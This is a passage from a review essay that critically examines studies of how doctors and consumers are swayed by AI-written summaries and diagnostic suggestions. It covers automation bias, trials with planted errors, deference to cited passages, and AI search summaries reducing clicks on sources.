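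The raters found about as many inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries (12) as in GPT-4's (11). One patient's diabetes drug had been increased because the patient tolerated it well, but GPT-4's summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason. The summary reported the drug and the increase correctly, but the wrong reason could lead the next doctor to increase the dose again.

The study has two serious weaknesses. The raters were co-authors, and they were right about 90 percent of the time when they guessed who had written a summary, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores. Ten consultations are also much easier to summarise than a thick hospital file.

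*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared physician-written and model-written summaries of 100 hospital stays. The 22 physicians who reviewed them rated the two kinds about equally overall. The model's summaries were more concise but less comprehensive, the opposite of what Shemtob and colleagues found. Whether a model leaves out more than a clinician appears to depend on the task and the prompt.

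### One sentence in the emergency department

Emergency physicians often begin their notes with a single sentence that combines the patient's history with the reason for the visit. This sentence can shape everything that follows, because the physician has usually never met the patient. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had 21 emergency physicians compare such sentences by GPT-4o with the ones that the treating physicians had written, without telling them which was which. Each of 99 visits had one reviewer, who gave scores from 1 to 5:

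| | GPT-4o | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Completeness | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Usefulness for decisions | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The reviewers preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and rated the two equal in 11. This preference is small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in the scores are too large for that.

The design of the comparison favoured the model. GPT-4o worked only from notes on an earlier admission, and the reviewers judged both sentences against those same notes. The treating physician had also seen and spoken to the patient. If the physician included a new symptom that the patient mentioned at the bedside, the reviewer would find no support for it in the notes and might rate the physician's sentence as less accurate. Golchini and colleagues removed 12 cases with an obvious mismatch and describe the remaining differences as likely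 upper bounds.

The reviewers' comments show how a single detail could affect care. One reviewer preferred a physician's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs and "would prompt me to see the patient sooner". Another preferred GPT-4o's sentence because the physician's left out a heart rhythm problem that might have caused the patient's fall.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o also sometimes presented a long-standing condition as the new complaint, or an old test result as a current one. A physician at the bedside is unlikely to make these mistakes. An old normal result presented as current could falsely reassure a doctor about today's chest pain. Adding three examples of physicians' sentences to the prompt made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

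### When the record is still within reach

Unlike these comparisons, which rate the text, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested what physicians could do with a summary. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the past six months. They had the record for every patient and, for half of the patients, also a summary by GPT-4o with a list of the source notes at the end.

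| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Time per patient | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

Neither difference was significant. With only about 30 completed questionnaires in each group, the summary could have reduced accuracy by about five points or raised it by nearly three. Physicians who had only the record still got about one question in eight wrong.

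When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 percent of the questions. Those who did so for more of the questions finished faster, but they chose how much to use it, so the summary may not be why they were faster. The physicians liked being able to check the sources, though some wanted to see them by hovering over a statement instead of scrolling to the end.

In ordinary practice, a summary may replace little of a clinician's reading. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* follows 17 clinicians in outpatient practices before and after they received a summary tool. Their average time reviewing the record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. The study had no comparison group, and the total doesn't separate time spent on the notes from time spent on the summary.

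The physicians in the heart-failure study trusted the summary alone for about 83 percent of questions on past heart procedures, but for only 28 percent of questions on whether the patient had a reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to accept a fact that is in the summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record. Going back to the record in such cases is sensible, but the questionnaire had told the physicians what to look for. On a real ward, a doctor who doesn't already suspect a problem has no such prompt to check the record.

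## Clinicians who receive a diagnostic suggestion

Some tools propose a diagnosis, unlike summaries of a patient's record, which can skew a doctor's judgement but leave the diagnosis to the doctor. In an experiment where the correct diagnosis is known, researchers can count how often doctors adopt a wrong suggestion and how often they ignore a correct one.

They first did this with medical images. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. All ten suggestions in a practice set were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

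| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines harm from wrong suggestions with help from right ones. The measure is also strict. For example, it counts confusing grades 1 and 2 as an error, even though both lead to routine screening.

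AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they looked at those cancers less often and more briefly.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) included a baseline without AI, which the mammography experiment lacked. The researchers showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary image model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

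Clinicians' unaided accuracy was 73.0 percent. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95 percent interval 7.2 to 15.5), about four times as much. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the biased prediction didn't significantly reduce the harm.

### Good advice that doctors didn't use

When researchers moved from image models to chatbots, the first prominent study found that access to a chatbot made little difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored both the reasoning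 and the final diagnosis.

Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95 percent interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

The comparison with GPT-4 alone is not entirely fair, however. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas eight of the 50 physicians had never used the chatbot. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which takes a model seconds but which physicians with ten minutes per case might cut short. The model's 16-point lead over unassisted physicians is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, because its score came from only three runs through the six cases.

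Later trials were more favourable. In one, reported by NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and further tests in five cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. But the effects vary, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

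### Planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors in Pakistan respond to bad advice, which a trial of good advice can't show (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

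Half of the physicians saw planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The physicians didn't have to look at the recommendations, and their training had taught them to be critical, yet their scores still dropped.

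These averages appear to cover all six cases, three of which had sound advice in both groups. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, those scores fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did would then be around 40 points. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 against 19.7), as one would expect if some physicians followed the bad advice and others rejected it.

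The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't distinguish actual harm from the missed benefit of good advice. The same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough estimate of that benefit from a test of GPT-4o among 60 physicians with AI training. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial's scores as 71.4 percent with the model and 42.6 percent without it, with an adjusted gain of 27.5 points.

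That gain is almost the same size as the estimated 28-point loss from a planted error. If the two trials were comparable, a physician with a flawed recommendation would have done about as well as one with no model. But they may not be comparable, because the physicians and possibly the cases were different. The flawed recommendations may therefore have done anything from serious harm to very little, compared with working without ChatGPT. Sánchez similarly concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

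### 110 answers corrected, 23 lost

Chanda and colleagues instead studied errors that the model made on its own. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up passages in guidelines and a textbook and cites them. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

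Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. Only one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. One can reconstruct the full breakdown of the 736 decisions from the published figures:

| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
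| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians accepted 64.3 percent of useful corrections (110 of 171), a measure called relative AI reliance. They kept 64.6 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong (31 of 48, with an interval from 51 to 78 percent), a measure called relative self-reliance. They did not copy the model blindly, but they gave up about one in three of the right answers that it contradicted.

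In 6 of the 23 lost answers, the model's suggestion matched the physician's correct answer, but the physician then switched to a wrong one, perhaps by mistake or after reconsidering, so harmful deference accounts for at most 17 of the losses.

When the physician and the model were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt. There was no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so we don't know how many physicians would have corrected their answers on their own.

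### Citations that seemed to support the answer

The physicians' reactions depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one of the cited passages supported the model's answer:

| | Citation seemed to support it | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

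Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice unless a citation seemed to support it, in which case they gave up a correct answer about two-thirds of the time.

This doesn't establish that the citations caused the deference, because the researchers didn't randomise how convincing the citations were. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. A physician who was already unsure and found the answer plausible might have read an ambiguous passage as support and switched, even though they would have switched without any citation. The questions may also differ in how subtle the model's mistake is, and a subtle mistake is both easier to find apparent support for and harder to spot.

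The 34.8 percent figure also comes from only 23 decisions. Its interval runs from 17 to 53 percent, so the real share could plausibly be half. The difference from 92 percent is too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is very uncertain.

On average, it made sense for physicians to follow a citation that seemed to support the model's answer. For questions that three physicians had rated, the model was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8 percent when most did not. Physicians who saw support corrected 93 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice. But a passage can be about the right disease without containing the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing this directly by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only concern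 the same topic.

### Why the average can improve anyway

The physicians accepted correct advice and resisted wrong advice at nearly the same rate. Even so, far more decisions changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, because the model was right in 171 of the decisions that the physicians initially got wrong, and wrong in only 48 of those they initially got right.

The model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so physicians who copied it every time would have scored 87.5 percent instead of 82.6. They would also have abandoned all 48 correct answers that it contradicted, instead of 17. A hospital that judged the tool only by its doctors' average accuracy would therefore have a reason to encourage deferring to the model, even though that habit makes the model's errors dangerous.

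The correct diagnoses that doctors abandon after seeing a tool's suggestion and the errors they correct belong to different patients. If a tool helps doctors catch five melanomas they had missed but causes them to miss one they had recognised, it does more good than harm overall but still harms the sixth patient. The hospital has a better chance of preventing that sixth error than of finding a tool that never makes one, because a doctor had already recognised the melanoma.

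Bentegeac and colleagues found far more underuse than deference. Their trial had 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and used GPT-5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier trials. Participants could list up to three diagnoses for each difficult kidney case. The list contained the right one in 57.5 percent of responses with GPT-5's suggestions and 37.2 percent without them. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 percent. When participants were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answers only 85 of 178 times.

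Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This probably overstates how well clinicians resisted incorrect suggestions, because the 69 seem to be all the initially right answers, not just those that GPT-5 contradicted. The group with GPT-5 started with 25.4 percent right, and if it made about half of the trial's 556 evaluations, it had roughly 70 right answers in total. The result therefore can't be compared with the 17 of 48 in dermatology.

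Before seeing any suggestion, the group with GPT-5 got 25.4 percent right, well below the 37.2 percent in the group that never received one. Chance may explain part of the difference, but participants who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer. The GPT-5 group improved by 32 points on its first answers but finished only 20 points above the group without suggestions. Chanda and colleagues' 11.8-point gain is also a before-and-after difference, with no separate comparison group, so it may be too high for the same reason.

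In both trials, the doctors chose an answer before they saw the model's, which probably made them less likely to defer to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a 2026 skin-diagnosis study with nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But clinicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion.

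### Would the doctor have made the same mistake alone?

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis that a model suggested may have reached it without the model's influence, because a case that leads a model to the wrong diagnosis can lead a doctor to it too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) presents a way to account for this.

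Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions. The researchers could therefore compare how often doctors agreed with its wrong suggestions when they could see them and when they couldn't.

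Doctors' first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) when the assistant was visible, and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) when it was hidden. So most of the matches with the assistant visible were probably errors the doctors would have made anyway, rather than deference. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, which is compatible with both no deference and a lot of it.

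Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in an adjusted 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. But the doctors without it couldn't use any other aids, and a reference book might have given them part of the same benefit. The team's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The benefit seemed to depend strongly on how hard the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. Some of this pattern would appear even if the assistant worked equally well on every case, because the researchers defined a case as easy if the doctors without the assistant had got it right. With 120 consultations spread over 40 cases, that classification rests on about three doctors per case. If all three happened to be right, the doctors with the assistant could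 only equal them or do worse, and the reverse holds if all three were wrong. A real difference is still plausible, since a doctor who already knows the answer has nothing to gain from suggestions and something to lose. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

### No visible change in specialists' notes

None of these experiments involved real patients. Tao and colleagues looked for deference in real consultations during their trial of PreA, a chatbot whose referral reports included preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. If specialists had adopted these uncritically, their notes should have differed from the notes on patients who hadn't used PreA. But the researchers detected no difference, and software distinguished the two sets of notes little better than chance.

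Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, especially because expert raters found the reports much more complete and relevant than the notes. If specialists had copied the reports, their notes should have improved. But the design discouraged copying, because specialists read the report on the patient's phone, for about 15 seconds on average, and couldn't paste it into the record.

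The result is much weaker evidence of what specialists do when a report is wrong. Suppose that 10 percent of the reports contained a wrong diagnosis and specialists adopted half of those. Only 5 in 100 notes would change, a difference that would be easy to miss when comparing whole sets of notes. The notes were also incomplete. In a sample that the researchers compared with the reports, roughly a quarter to a third of the entries on history, diagnosis and tests were blank. About two-thirds of the diagnoses matched the report, but a match can mean that the specialist followed the report or that both were right.

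The specialists themselves thought the reports had influenced them. Of the 111, 72 rated PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among the most valuable features. A suggestion can confirm a diagnosis or speed it up without changing it. But a specialist who values that confirmation might also find a wrong suggestion reassuring.

### The share of wrong advice

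How harmful a diagnostic tool looks in a trial depends heavily on how often its advice is wrong, and researchers can set that rate. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also had planted errors in half of its cases. Jabbour and colleagues used the biased model for half of the AI-assisted cases. In the mammography experiment, the advice was wrong in 30 percent of cases after the practice set. CORA, which had no planted errors, was wrong in 12.5 percent of decisions.

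With Chanda and colleagues' breakdown, one can estimate what would have happened at other error rates. When CORA was right, physicians' accuracy rose by 16.1 points, and when it was wrong, accuracy fell by 18.5. For Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians, the equivalent figures are a gain of 2.9 points with the ordinary model and a loss of 11.3 with the biased one. The net effect on accuracy, in percentage points, would then be:

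| Share of cases with bad advice | Dermatology physicians | Hospital clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16.1 | +2.9 |
| 10% | +12.7 | +1.5 |
| 20% | +9.2 | +0.1 |
| 30% | +5.8 | −1.4 |
| 50% | −1.2 | −4.2 |

The same tool can look very helpful or slightly harmful even when doctors respond to it in the same way. If an error in one of Qazi and colleagues' cases lowered the score on that case by 28 points, a chatbot that made such errors in 5 percent of cases would lower the average score by only 1.4 points compared with one that made none.

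The table is based on the assumption that doctors respond to a given suggestion the same way at every error rate, which is doubtful. Frequent errors make doctors suspicious, whereas a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row may hardly check the next. A trial with six cases per doctor cannot measure this complacency.

Planted errors also fall on different cases from natural errors. Models tend to make mistakes on cases that doctors also find hard. The dermatology physicians were initially right on 73 percent of the questions that CORA got right and 52 percent of those it got wrong. If a researcher plants errors in cases that doctors would otherwise diagnose correctly, those errors can turn more right answers into wrong ones than natural errors could.

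*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports how pathologists read lung tissue with a very accurate image model. The model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the model's error in 93 of those 120, but this overstates deference to the model, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without it. Only 12 readings went from right to wrong, or about 1 in 440 of the total.

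The harm seems to have been rare mainly because the model was rarely wrong, not because the pathologists were unusually good at resisting bad advice. They could have been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings, the 12 in which they lost a right answer plus the 27 in which they didn't match the model's error. So they lost at least 31 percent of the right answers that the model contradicted, close to the 35 percent in dermatology. Some of the 12 may simply reflect inconsistency between two readings of the same slide.

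## Whether people notice the skew and correct for it

The doctors who gave up a right answer had at least compared two opinions, but most people who read a summary have nothing to compare it with. If a summary of a headset's reviews leaves out complaints about the microphone, a shopper may not suspect that anything is missing, and may think they like the headset because of its star rating rather than the summary. They may buy it without opening the reviews, or read the reviews and still like the headset more than if they had never seen the summary.

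There are four separate questions: whether people detect a skewed text, whether they know it influenced them, whether they consult the source, and whether the source undoes the effect. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. Someone who suspects nothing may still read the reviews out of habit and form a fair opinion, while someone who distrusts AI may be swayed anyway.

### Errors that readers let through

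Detection is easiest to study when a text contains a definite error. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study for clinicians, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, so one unusually subtle error doesn't explain the result.

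Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. That is understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, but it means that a clinic couldn't learn about the errors by asking its doctors whether they trust the drafts.

Biro and colleagues measured what physicians changed, so a physician who noticed a mistake but left it in because they considered it harmless would count as having missed it. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so we don't know whether they would have made fewer mistakes writing the replies themselves.

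Clinicians can be much better at catching errors. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians may do better because they have just seen the patient and can compare the note with what they remember of the conversation. But omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the review, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

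Steering is even harder to detect, because the response may contain no errors. In Salvi and colleagues' study, only about one in five shoppers noticed that an openly persuasive chatbot was promoting certain books.

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, found something similar when they showed 144 people simulated online discussions. AI-written summaries of what commenters had argued made polarised threads look balanced, and participants' opinions changed less as a result. This could happen because a sentence like "Some commenters support the bus lane, while others worry about traffic" (an invented example) fits a thread split nine to one as well as one split evenly, and leaves out how angry the two sides are. When the researchers instead showed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved towards the majority more than they did after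 reading the comments alone.

A misleading summary can therefore also influence people by keeping them from changing their minds. A study that measures only changes of opinion would miss this effect.

### A digest and four reviews

Wang and colleagues' experiment with Amazon digests is the most direct test of whether reading the source undoes a summary's effect. For every product, half of the 278 participants read the digest before a set of four reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Both groups rated the product after reading the digest and after reading the reviews. Across the four products, each person saw every combination of positive and negative digests and reviews. The positive sets contained top-ranked four- and five-star reviews, and the negative sets contained one- and two-star reviews, all shown without their star ratings.

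On average, people's attitude moved 0.64 points towards the digest on a five-point scale, and their intention to buy moved 0.61 points. The size of the shift depended greatly on what the digest said and when people saw it. For someone with an average earlier rating, the researchers' model implies these shifts in attitude towards the digest:

| | Digest before the reviews | Digest after the reviews |
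|---|---|---|
| Negative digest | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive digest | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The results for purchase intention were similar. A digest shifted it more than twice as much when it came before the reviews as when it came after them, whereas the reviews had about the same effect in either position.

Wang and colleagues describe this as anchoring, though they add that reviews, unlike digests, can displace an anchor. But if people simply stuck to their first impression, reviews should also have lost influence when they came second. Perhaps people consider reviews better evidence, so a digest adds little once they have read some reviews.

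People showed the same preference when the two sources conflicted. They moved 0.67 points further towards the reviews than when the sources agreed, but only 0.08 points further towards the digest. These averages understate the difference, because a source can only conflict with one that the reader has already seen. The effect must therefore come from the half of cases in which the source came second, where it would be roughly 1.3 points for reviews and 0.2 for digests.

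So the reviews did correct a misleading first impression to a large extent, at least for people who read them straight afterwards.

### Whether people moved, and how far

The same average shift can come from very different behaviour. If ten shoppers move by an average of 0.6 points, six of them may have moved one point each, or two may have moved three points each. Many of the ratings in the experiment didn't change at all. These are the shares of attitude ratings that stayed the same after each source:

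| | Sources agreed | Sources disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 43.2% | 22.5% |
| Digest | 55.0% | 46.2% |

Wang and colleagues therefore added a two-part analysis. The first part estimates whether a rating changed in either direction. The second uses only the ratings that changed to estimate how far they moved towards the source.

For reviews, disagreement between the two sources multiplied the odds that a person would change their rating by 2.65, and those who changed it moved about half a point further. For digests, disagreement multiplied the odds by only about 1.4, and those who changed their rating moved no further than usual. When the two sources agreed, fewer people responded to the digest than to the reviews, but those who did moved just as far. The digest had less effect mainly because many people ignored it, rather than because everyone discounted it a little.

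### Were negative digests really stronger?

When the digest came first, a negative one moved people about five times as far as a positive one. Wang and colleagues conclude that negative digests have more influence, as earlier research found for negative reviews. But some, perhaps most, of the difference may come from where people started.

Shoppers gave their first rating after reading the seller's own description, which probably left a good impression. A shopper who starts at 4 on a 1-to-5 scale can go up by one point but down by three. If positive and negative digests are equally persuasive and each moves people half of the available distance, the positive one adds 0.5 points and the negative one subtracts 1.5, so the negative one looks three times as strong.

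Including the earlier rating in the statistical model doesn't solve this, because the researchers assumed it has the same effect for both kinds of digest. But a high starting rating should increase the shift after a negative digest and reduce it after a positive one. Wang and colleagues don't report the average starting ratings. A simple check would be to look only at people who started at 3, since they could move two points in either direction.

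The negative digests for the garbage bags, the leash and the changing table described some features as "mixed", while the positive digests praised everything. It's surprising that the milder negative digests had more effect, unless the unbroken praise sounded like advertising.

Comparing the positive and negative digests with each other, instead of with the starting point, avoids the problem. Each person saw one of the two at random, so the groups' starting ratings should be similar. The digest's tone made a difference of about 1.8 points in attitude when the digest came before the reviews and about 0.8 points when it came after. These figures are valid whether or not people started near the top of the scale.

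Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found much less asymmetry. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, summaries that stressed benefits moved attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations and those that stressed harms moved them by 0.27. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Summaries that stressed harms appeared to have more effect on intended behaviour and policy views, but those differences could be due to chance.

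The order effect was also much smaller in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations and had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. A search page shows everything at once, so people can look at the links first even if the summary is at the top. Wang and colleagues' participants had to read one source and give a rating before they could see the other. This makes the order effect easier to measure, but probably also larger than it would be on a real product page.

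### What people thought had helped them

After each product, Wang and colleagues' participants ranked the three sources by how helpful they had been. Reviews ranked far ahead, averaging 1.33, while the description (2.31) and the digest (2.36) were about level. One participant wrote that they "listen to people over AI."

The researchers then compared these rankings with how far each source had actually moved people. In about two-thirds of cases, people ranked the source that had moved them more higher. Their mistakes were lopsided. For purchase intention, in 27.8 percent of cases the digest had moved people more but they ranked the reviews higher, while they made the opposite mistake in only 4.8 percent. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance, meaning that a source moves people more than they report or believe. They also report that the digest had the larger influence in about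 28 percent of cases, but people ranked it above the reviews in only 15.6 percent.

These numbers don't quite fit together. If people ranked the digest higher in 15.6 percent of cases and were wrong in 4.8 percent, they may have been right in as many as 10.8 percent. The digest also influenced people more in those cases, so the total share of cases where it did so could be as high as 38.6 percent instead of 28. The exact figure depends on how the researchers counted ties, which they don't explain. A higher total would make the gap between influence and ranking wider than they report.

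The bigger problem is that a source can be helpful without changing someone's rating. Suppose a shopper rates a leash 3 after the description, 4 after a positive digest, and still 4 after four positive reviews. The researchers' measure attributes the whole change to the digest. But the reviews may have been more helpful, because they gave details and confirmed what the digest said. The shopper might also have reached 4 from the reviews alone. The digest came first and the reviews agreed with it in about a quarter of all cases, so this could explain many of the apparent mistakes. Participants also had to rank the sources, so someone who found all three useful still had to put one last.

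Wang and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and they present it as exploratory. A better test would be to ask people what rating they would have given without the digest, then compare their answers with the ratings of people who never saw one.

People were partly aware of what had influenced them. The sources they ranked higher tended to have more influence, although the correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.25. Distrust may also offer some protection. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries that stressed benefits had less effect on the attitudes of people who trusted AI less. Summaries that stressed harms had less effect on the intended behaviour and policy views of people who trusted AI less, but trust made no clear difference to how these summaries affected attitudes.

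Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all the information they needed. When the digest and the reviews agreed, 89.3 percent of the answers indicated that they did. When one was positive and the other negative, 80.6 percent still did. Some of the people who felt fully informed despite the conflict may have noticed it and believed the reviews.

These results are hard to apply to an actual shop because real digests seldom contradict the reviews so completely. Readers have a clear reason to doubt a digest that praises a camera's reliability when four complaints about the camera follow it. Reviews may correct a subtler skew less well, because a digest that leaves out one common complaint gives readers no clear reason to doubt it, especially if the four reviews at the top of the page don't mention the complaint either.

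Being asked to buy for a friend may also matter. Someone spending their own money might read more carefully, or have a firmer opinion that neither source could easily change.

### How often people open the source

Participants in Wang and colleagues' study had to look at the reviews. Outside the study, people can stop after the summary, and the best data on how often they do come from web searches.

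Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary, which typically had 67 words. These are some of the things people did next, as a share of visits to each kind of page:

| | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
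| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1 percent may be slightly too low, because Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which pages had summaries, and Google may have shown something different in March. Still, people clearly don't check the cited sources often. Without a summary, they clicked on a result only 15 percent of the time, so summaries aren't the main reason most searches end without a click.

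The comparison could be misleading, because Google shows summaries for particular kinds of searches. In 2025, 60 percent of searches that began with a question word produced one, and someone checking when the clocks change may not need to click on anything. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Pew data, adjusting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high with a summary as without one. With a summary, the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high for ordinary searches, but about 1.2 times as high for searches phrased as questions.

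An experiment has since confirmed that summaries reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), more than 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search when the summary was removed and 0.38 when it was shown, so summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 percent and add that links inside the summaries received about 8 percent of all clicks. Pew's figures imply a similar share, about one click in nine.

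The participants generally didn't realise what the extension was doing, and those without summaries reported finding information just as easily. The summaries reduced how much else people read, apparently without people noticing a difference. The drop in clicks came mostly from summaries at the top of the page. A summary in that position makes the first impression and also makes people less likely to read anything that could correct it.

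Summaries may have a similar effect on online discussions. In two experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, 2026) found that people wrote better comments but engaged less when there was a summary.

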